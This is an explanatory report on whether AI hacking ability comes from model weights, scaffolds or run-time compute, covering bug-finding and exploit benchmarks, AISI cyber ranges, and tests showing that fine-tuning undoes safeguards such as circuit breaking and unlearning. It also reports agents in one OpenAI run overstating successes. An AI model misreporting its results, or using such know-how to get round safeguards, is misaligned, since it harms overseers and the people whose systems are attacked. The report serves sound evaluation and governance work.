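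Anthropic's better evidence for the role of the weights comes from running older models through the same tests. One test covers about a thousand open-source projects, with a single run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories, between two and four times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, depending on whether the older model's counts for the two categories overlap. Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program, the most serious category, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The new weights therefore improved both bug-finding and exploitation, but they improved exploitation much more.

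### Small models and the showcased flaws

Fort argued within days, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model". Fort founded AISLE, which sells an automated system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE gave the code behind Anthropic's public examples to small, cheap models, many of them open-weight.

All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Each answered a single prompt without tools, and seven gave the same figure as Anthropic for how much room the vulnerable block of memory had left before it overflowed.

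But AISLE gave the models only the function that contained the flaw and told them that the function handled data arriving from the network, whereas Anthropic's agents started with an entire operating system. Fort says these were narrow tests that did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. He argues that a well-designed scaffold would isolate the right function, and a cheap model could then do the rest.

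The OpenBSD flaw was harder because spotting it requires working out how several harmless-looking conditions combine. Of eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole explanation. Kimi K2 came close, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the code as safe. The prompt also gave the models a hint by telling them to consider the particular comparison operations on which the flaw depends, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum.

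After publication, a reader gave the smallest model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs, and three models wrongly called it vulnerable every time. Those three models' verdicts therefore gave no information about whether the flaw was there. They had still described the real flaw correctly in the old code, so their success was more than a lucky guess.

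False alarms matter far more in a search of a whole program than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw, and a model catches all 10 but also flags 30% of the rest. The model would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and a person would have to read around 300 reports for each real flaw. Fort accepts the problem and says it shows why the surrounding system has to filter the model's output. That is consistent with his argument, but the argument then depends on a filter that these experiments did not include.

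Larger models did not always do better at avoiding false alarms. AISLE also gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but discards the dangerous input. Several small open-weight models noticed this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 did not. The example comes from a well-known public test and may have been in the models' training data, so it is weak evidence about real software.

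AISLE's record is some evidence for its position. The company says outside developers have confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it reported, in over 30 projects. It also says Anthropic's models did not consistently do better than others in its system, but it does not say how many flaws each model found. According to the forum essay, AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a scaffold that narrowed the search for cheap models, but did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw.

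AISLE sells its system, so it has a commercial reason to say that the system matters more than the model. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, danger was only part of the reason.

### Putting the search back

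Two other security companies gave models more of the search to do. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. It told each model which file to examine. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent checked each section and could look at other files. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models eight times each, with a short prompt asking them to find the vulnerability. The models received the whole file in one condition and only the flawed function in the other.

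Both companies tested Opus 4.6 on both flaws. The table shows the number of runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw, including runs in which it only partly explained the flaw.

| What Opus 4.6 received | Tester | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, in one prompt | Semgrep | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The whole file, with a separate agent for each section | Vidoc Security | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
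| Only the flawed function | Semgrep | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The same model went from missing both flaws to finding them every time, and in Vidoc's case the model divided up the file itself. The scaffold only had to make the model look carefully at every section, without any information about where the flaw was, which supports Fort's view of how scaffolds help. But the comparison has weaknesses: the two companies used different scoring rules, Vidoc made only three runs, and its agents could inspect the rest of the project. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 also mentioned the right function in seven of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs, after first naming something else.

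The scaffold's effect varied by model. In Vidoc's version, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs but never found the OpenBSD one. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's examples in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, but both reproduced a flaw in Botan, another encryption library.

When shown only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 explained two of the three conditions behind the OpenBSD flaw in seven of its eight runs and all three in the other, according to Semgrep's tables. An expert could probably have completed the partial explanations. These results are better than the forum essay implies when it concludes from Semgrep's experiment that the models mostly failed even when shown the right function. When given the whole file, none of the five models explained the flaw completely.

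None of these tests covered choosing which files to scan, which Anthropic's scaffold left to the model. Vidoc Security says scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning a thousand files with a public model would cost less than $30,000, not much more than Anthropic's OpenBSD search. Such a test would also have to count false alarms in the files with no known flaw, but it would show much more clearly whether Mythos Preview's discoveries depended on its weights.

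Anthropic's own statements suggest that many serious flaws could be found without Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues say they had found such flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with Opus 4.6, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed all 112 flaws they found with that model and reported to it. They say Mythos Preview finds more flaws, and more severe ones.

### Exploits with the scaffold held fixed

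AISLE's tests provide little evidence about exploit development. The company asked models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible plans, but it did not have them build or run anything. None proposed the delivery method that Mythos Preview had used. Fort suggests that the strongest models may have a real advantage in inventing such methods, but expects the gap to narrow once smaller models have tools.

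In experiments where models had tools, the gap between models was very large. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits were not complete attacks on Firefox users.

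Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern on two benchmarks built by academic researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model works in the same scaffold, with up to 300 turns, and a program checks the results. Mythos Preview became able to run arbitrary code in 21 cases, and no other model did so in that scaffold. One other model did so in 2 cases with a proprietary scaffold. A better scaffold therefore added 2 successes, while switching to Mythos Preview's weights added 21. Someone might build a scaffold that helps the older models much more, but nobody had shown one at the time of the report.

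ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws in many programs, including Linux, and gives a model two hours for each. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both ran in Claude Code, so only the model differed. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Including attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one, the totals were 36 and 226.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The two researchers who built ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, checked its transcripts and results, which makes it better evidence than Anthropic's internal Firefox test. ExploitGym switched off the standard defences in its main test, so its scores overstate what a model could do against a well-protected computer.

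### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. Unlike the companies in this dispute, it does not sell a bug-finding system or a cyber model. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

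Earlier reports had rated the two models equal, but some had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. The index takes its scores from company reports and public leaderboards, which used different scaffolds, so some of the 7-month lead could reflect better scaffolding of Claude models. The controlled results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym make it unlikely that better scaffolding accounts for most of the lead.

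Epoch AI found no bug-finding benchmark that could still separate the best models, so it counted officially recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations were searching much harder and also using a better model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

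Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful test because its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported one real flaw, of low severity, and four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. If it were far better at finding flaws, it should have found more that they had missed, unless few were left. The forum essay argues that few were left, since curl is smaller and less exposed than a browser or an operating system. It also reports that Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview, although that count has the same problem with spending.

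XBOW, the company behind the GPT-5 comparison, takes a more favourable view of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW found the model extremely powerful for auditing source code but less so for confirming that an exploit works. The forum essay adds that Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on websites when both had only the code and could not probe the live site. This comparison of models on a discovery task suggests that Epoch, in its caution, may be understating a real advance. XBOW also found that the model was too literal and sometimes overstated the practical importance of a flaw.

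Epoch AI thinks that the new model's advantage in discovery lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Skill at building exploits helps with discovery, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues asked human experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. In a large search, accurate reports can save more effort than finding extra candidates.

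### Eight models in Hacktron's scaffold

Security companies often change the model in a system while leaving most of the software alone. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, recommends treating models as interchangeable parts and using one to find flaws and another to check them. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), from the automated security testing company Hacktron, measures the effect of swapping the model.

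Hacktron tested whether eight models could rediscover 15 flaws that developers had fixed in Fider, a small open-source web application. Fider's developers published the fixes after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the agents had no internet access. Hacktron also ran two of the models in scaffolds supplied by the models' own developers. The score gives more weight to more serious flaws.

| Model | Scaffold | Flaws found, of 15 | Weighted score |
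|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 8 | 69% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 7 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 3 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 49% |
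| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 43% |

Switching models changed the score by up to 69 points, so the scaffold did not make the models interchangeable. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5.5's score by 40 points and Opus 4.8's by only 3. DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's scaffold did better than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, so on this program an attacker or defender using freely available weights in a good scaffold would have had an advantage over someone using a stronger model in a general-purpose scaffold.

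Finding one critical flaw, which allowed a stranger to take over accounts, took both a strong model and the right scaffold. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it in Hacktron's scaffold, and GPT-5.5 missed it in Codex. Pedhapati and colleagues attribute the scaffold's advantage partly to coverage, because it works through the whole program in a fixed order, while a general-purpose agent decides what to read and when to stop.

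These results seem to come from one run per configuration on one program, so a difference of one or two flaws means little. Two companies that build AI scaffolds first reported the 15 flaws, so the test may favour similar systems. The score counts only known flaws, so false alarms don't lower it. Hacktron sells the scaffold that came out ahead. Hacktron does not know why Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, but suggests safety restrictions or too much second-guessing as possible causes.

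### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, offers a much larger comparison, with less control over what changed. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits for $513,690, each giving someone with an ordinary account full control of a computer. In mid-October, an unreleased model produced 948 for $1,213,430. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model, had developed 24.

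Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages of the October run. One group of agents selected about 7% of the code as worth auditing, and a second group found 2,308 possible flaws in that portion within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated computer and succeeded with 1,724. Agents then wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI counted as 948 after grouping those that relied on the same flaw. Human researchers review the exploits and repairs before sending them to Linux's developers.

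Some of the increase since July is due to spending. At July's cost of about $3,090 per exploit, October's budget would have bought roughly 390 exploits. The rest of the increase came from a drop in the cost per exploit, to about $1,280. The new model is the obvious candidate for causing that drop, but OpenAI also changed its pipeline at some point. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the assigned one, so OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

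Help Net Security gives no date for that run, so the change may have come before or after July. A stricter check would lower the count, so it cannot by itself explain the rise. But if OpenAI audited more of the kernel in October or improved the agents' prompts, those changes would account for some of the gain. The costs are also in credits at prices OpenAI sets, so they don't reliably measure the computing used. The rise from 166 to 948 is therefore weaker evidence about the weights than ExploitBench, where the scaffold and the number of turns stayed the same.

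Outsiders have partly confirmed that the flaws and exploits are real. OpenAI showed some of the exploitation techniques to independent kernel experts, who had not seen them before. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, Linux's developers had fixed 61 of the flaws, and another 299 were under public discussion. TechRadar infers from the quick fixes that not every flaw was new, and says the report reads like "guerilla marketing" for a model OpenAI had not yet named. Nobody outside the company could repeat the October run without access to that model.

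OpenAI expects that within a few years, frontier models will probably be able to find any flaw in a program, and that less capable models may be able to write the exploits once someone discloses the flaws. Fort proposes nearly the reverse, with cheap models finding flaws and only the strongest models building difficult attacks. The 2026 results fit Fort's view better, since older models could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench but almost never exploit them. Both could still be right at different times, because the "less capable" models of a few years from now may be as good at exploit development as Mythos Preview was in April.

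## What does more computing at run time add?

OpenAI's October search of Linux had more than twice the budget of its July search, which accounted for some of the extra exploits. Extra run-time compute can allow one longer run, which gives the model time to reason, test its ideas and recover from mistakes. It can also allow many attempts at the same task, each starting from scratch, or several agents that divide a job and share their results.

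Cooperating agents can gain more than separate attempts because they can combine partial successes. In the earlier hypothetical example of a program with five functions, combining ten drafts of each function gave a 12% chance of a correct program, while ten separate drafts of the whole program gave about 0.01%. Combining partial successes works only if the job splits into parts and something can check the combinations. The gain from separate attempts is simpler, and a short formula describes it.

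### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes an experiment that gives realistic values for p. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He gave three models the same 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told them to look for this type of flaw, and ran each model 100 times. The models had no tools, only a script that repeated the request and saved the answers. He then gave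 o3 about 12,000 lines that contained the same flaw.

The last two columns of the table apply the formula to his results.

| Model | Code shown | Runs that found the flaw | Chance of success in 30 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 92% | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | 60% | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | Between 0% and about 60% | 100 or more |
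| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 26% | 299 |

By these figures, about 82 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7 could match 30 runs of o3. Repeated runs can therefore make up for a weaker model, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw in 100 runs. More runs would help only if its true success rate is above zero, and 100 failures do not show whether it is. A model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. With 8 successes in 100 runs, o3's true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, and the range for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is about 0.6% to 8.5%. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that o3 was better.

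### Recognising a success

The formula gives the chance that at least one output is correct, which is useful only if something can identify the correct one. In the runs with the shorter code, o3 produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, and found nothing in the other 66. (Heelan's counts add up to 102, so at least one of them is slightly off.) Thirty runs would produce two or three correct reports and about eight false ones on average, which a person could check in a reasonable time. With the longer code, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50, and he doubted he would have read every report carefully.

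Repetition often works better in hacking than it did here, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. Heelan's models could not run anything. If they could have tested their guesses on a running copy of the server, as Anthropic's agents did with OpenBSD, they might have filtered out most of the false reports before he saw them.

### One task or an average over many

Independence is a reasonable assumption for Heelan's runs, since each began with the same text and no memory of the others. The formula is less reliable when p is an average over different tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 8% of attempts across a benchmark because it solves half of the tasks on 16% of attempts and can never solve the other half. After 30 attempts at each task, it will have solved nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the benchmark. With p set to the 8% average,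 the formula would give 92%.

Attempts on a real target can also affect one another. A failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then close the route the next attempt would have used.

### Changing the odds of each attempt

Repeating a run doesn't change p, the chance that each run succeeds, but a better scaffold can raise it. When Heelan showed o3 only the relevant 3,300 lines instead of 12,000, its success rate rose from 1% to 8%. With the longer extract, he would have needed about 250 runs instead of 30 for a 92% chance of at least one success. Each run would also have included nearly four times as much text, so o3 would have had to read about 30 times as much in total.

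However, Heelan's choice of code gave the model some help. He already knew the flaw, and he included one command's code and every function it called, down to the depth needed to understand that flaw. He argued that an automated tool could do the same for each command. Such a tool would not know which command contained the flaw, so it would have to repeat the 30 runs for every command. With about 30 commands of similar size, the saving would disappear.

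The reports from the longer extract also described a real flaw in Linux that Heelan had not known about. It was in the code that handles logging off, which was not in the shorter extract. Repeating a single prompt was enough to find this flaw, so even o3, a model from early 2025, could do more than its 1% success rate on the known flaw might suggest.

### One long run or ten short ones

With a fixed budget, making more attempts leaves less computing for each one. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this trade-off in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold. They compared a single run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

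Ten short runs raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to repair software step by step, the share of tasks solved rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and the short runs did better only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens. Below that, each run ended before the model could finish much work.

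Newer models generally gained less from splitting the computing budget across several runs, and this trend held on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. That test had only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. Newer models seem better at noticing and recovering from mistakes, so they benefit less from starting over.

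The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. In a related experiment, the researchers let models submit repeated answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 percentage points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. An attacker can find out whether an exploit works by testing it, but someone asking for a plan they cannot test has no such feedback.

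### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

AISI and Irregular, the security firm that had tested GPT-5, each gave models unusually large token budgets on their own hacking challenges. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, and compaction let the models keep working after their context window filled up. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in or after November 2025 kept improving at the larger budgets, while older ones gained less. All the models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably comes from their weights, although AISI cautions that it cannot precisely separate the effects of scaffold and weights.

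Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens. The most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60, so a 650-million-token run would cost less than about $800 at the same prices. Testers have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, but an attacker may need only one success.

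The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. An increase makes sense, though, because AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

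### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, require much longer attacks than these challenges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and a collection of standard hacking tools.

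Nearly all the models AISI tested ran with a limit of 100 million tokens, and none completed the range with fewer than 30 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, with the full budget, Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

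A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. AISI notes that results can change substantially between versions of the same model, without a new release. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, though the results on the second range make a real improvement more likely.

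Most of the models gained from budgets well above 10 million tokens, but some levelled off before the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analysed five models on The Last Ones. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still making progress when they reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but after completing many steps. AISI's earlier post reported that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

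The researchers used a generous definition of progress, a gain of at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, which is about a third of a step on a 32-step range. The evidence is also thinner at larger budgets for some models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

If an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt could retry freely, five attempts would give an 83% chance of taking over the network. The ranges allowed such retries because they had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

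### A harder network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a cyber range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The gap between Sol and the Astra models is too large for a few more attempts to close.

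GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, so a limit of 10 million would have hidden at least half of its successes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer weights made the same attack cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more attempts with each generation.

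The result overstates the danger in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's external computers. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the result, so it is not an upper limit.

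### Training compute as a measure of danger

Some AI rules apply specifically to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that run-time compute undermines this approach because users can raise a model's performance after training. He based this on earlier estimates that ten times more run-time compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. He suggested a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in run-time compute as about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute.

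For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 calculations, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual run-time compute. That is four tenfold increases, and 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 calculations. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 calculations would not cover the developer's model. The result depends heavily on the 0.7. The earlier estimates range from 0.5 to 1, which would put the equivalent training compute anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28.

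Multiplying everyone's run-time compute by 10,000 would be ruinously expensive, but Ord worried that someone might use that much more compute on a few important tasks. An attacker with one valuable target might have reason to do this. A company cannot use extra pretraining so selectively, because a larger model costs more to run on every task, including the easy ones.

The main objection to Ord's argument is that extra compute helps only if the model can use it. Ord acknowledged that many methods reach a plateau that no budget can overcome, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more compute might waste most of it. Developers have raised these plateaus by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason for longer, as Goemans and colleagues also noted. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching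 a plateau. AISI's later results fit this explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the 32-step range while newer models kept improving in the same kind of scaffold. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for models already trained to work on long tasks, and weak for older ones.

Ord considered fixing this with two thresholds. Regulators would cover every model above the higher threshold, but models between the two only if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He thought this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. A rule that counted run-time compute would be harder still, because it would have to regulate how people use models, not just which models exist.

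Dependence on run-time compute can also reduce some risks. If a model needs a lot of computing to be dangerous, someone who steals its weights or downloads an open-weight model still has to pay for that computing. Ord expected both kinds of access to become less valuable for this reason. This would limit large-scale misuse more than a single attack, because at the prices AISI reported, a successful attack on its hardest network cost a few hundred dollars.

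Developers can also spend run-time compute during training, so the distinction between training and run-time compute is not sharp. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves, and a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which put some of what the search had added into the weights. They repeated this process until the network stopped improving.

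Without the search, the final network had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results and puts the best humans in the low 3,000s. With the search, it reached 5,185. The network had gained a great deal of ability from forty days of training, but it still played far better with more computing at run time.

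## Can retrieval or fine-tuning restore knowledge left out of training?

Almost every experiment described so far measured how much more people could get out of a finished model. In a more direct test of the training view, researchers train two models in the same way, except that one never sees texts on a certain subject. They then try to give that model the missing knowledge. If training determines what a model can do, the attempt should fail.

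O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Safeguards added after pretraining tend to hide knowledge without removing it, and earlier studies had undone them with a few hundred fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) or fewer. A model that never learned the material would have no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover.

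### Training without the biology

The experiment targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons research. Specialists wrote these questions as a harmless stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, and the experiment did not involve dangerous instructions.

Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from research papers on these subjects, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless, so only 5% were removed. In tests, the word list caught 98%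 of the relevant texts, but about half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. All the models had the same design and 6.9 billion weights. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same token total. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

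A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also had the model rate each possible answer separately, so that it could not compare the options. Random guessing scores 25% in the first two columns of the table, and the last column averages four tests of general ability.

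| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering reduced the models to roughly guessing when they could not compare the options, and their general ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model did not know much either. It scored 36.3% on the second check, while Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized Meta model with much more training, scored 46.3%. The filter therefore removed a modest amount of knowledge. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of what a person could do with the model in a laboratory, which a trial with novices has tested more directly.

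### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that retrains the model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

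*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar weakness in unlearning, another way of suppressing knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples fully restored what the models seemed to have forgotten. Fine-tuning on hacking material could also restore biology knowledge. Hacking material cannot teach biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Casper said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper by O'Brien and colleagues makes a more cautious claim. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could cheaply run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions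 cost more than $200,000 and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

The attack also used little text compared with what the filter removed. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strong filter removed more than 40 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning used less than 1% as many. Much of the deleted text was irrelevant, so this percentage doesn't measure how much knowledge was restored. Still, the experiment cannot show what an attacker with far more material would achieve.

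### Putting the answer in the prompt

Retrieval takes fewer resources than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights. To test retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The model being tested received only the question in the closed-book version, and also received the abstract in the open-book version, as if a search tool had found it.

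The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. They had learned enough from ordinary text to find an answer in a paragraph on a subject missing from their training. Their latent capability therefore depends heavily on whether the scaffold is allowed to include the relevant papers.

Circuit breaking worked better on the open-book test because it disrupts the model's handling of a subject wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted the test, but no combination of safeguards withstood it together with fine-tuning.

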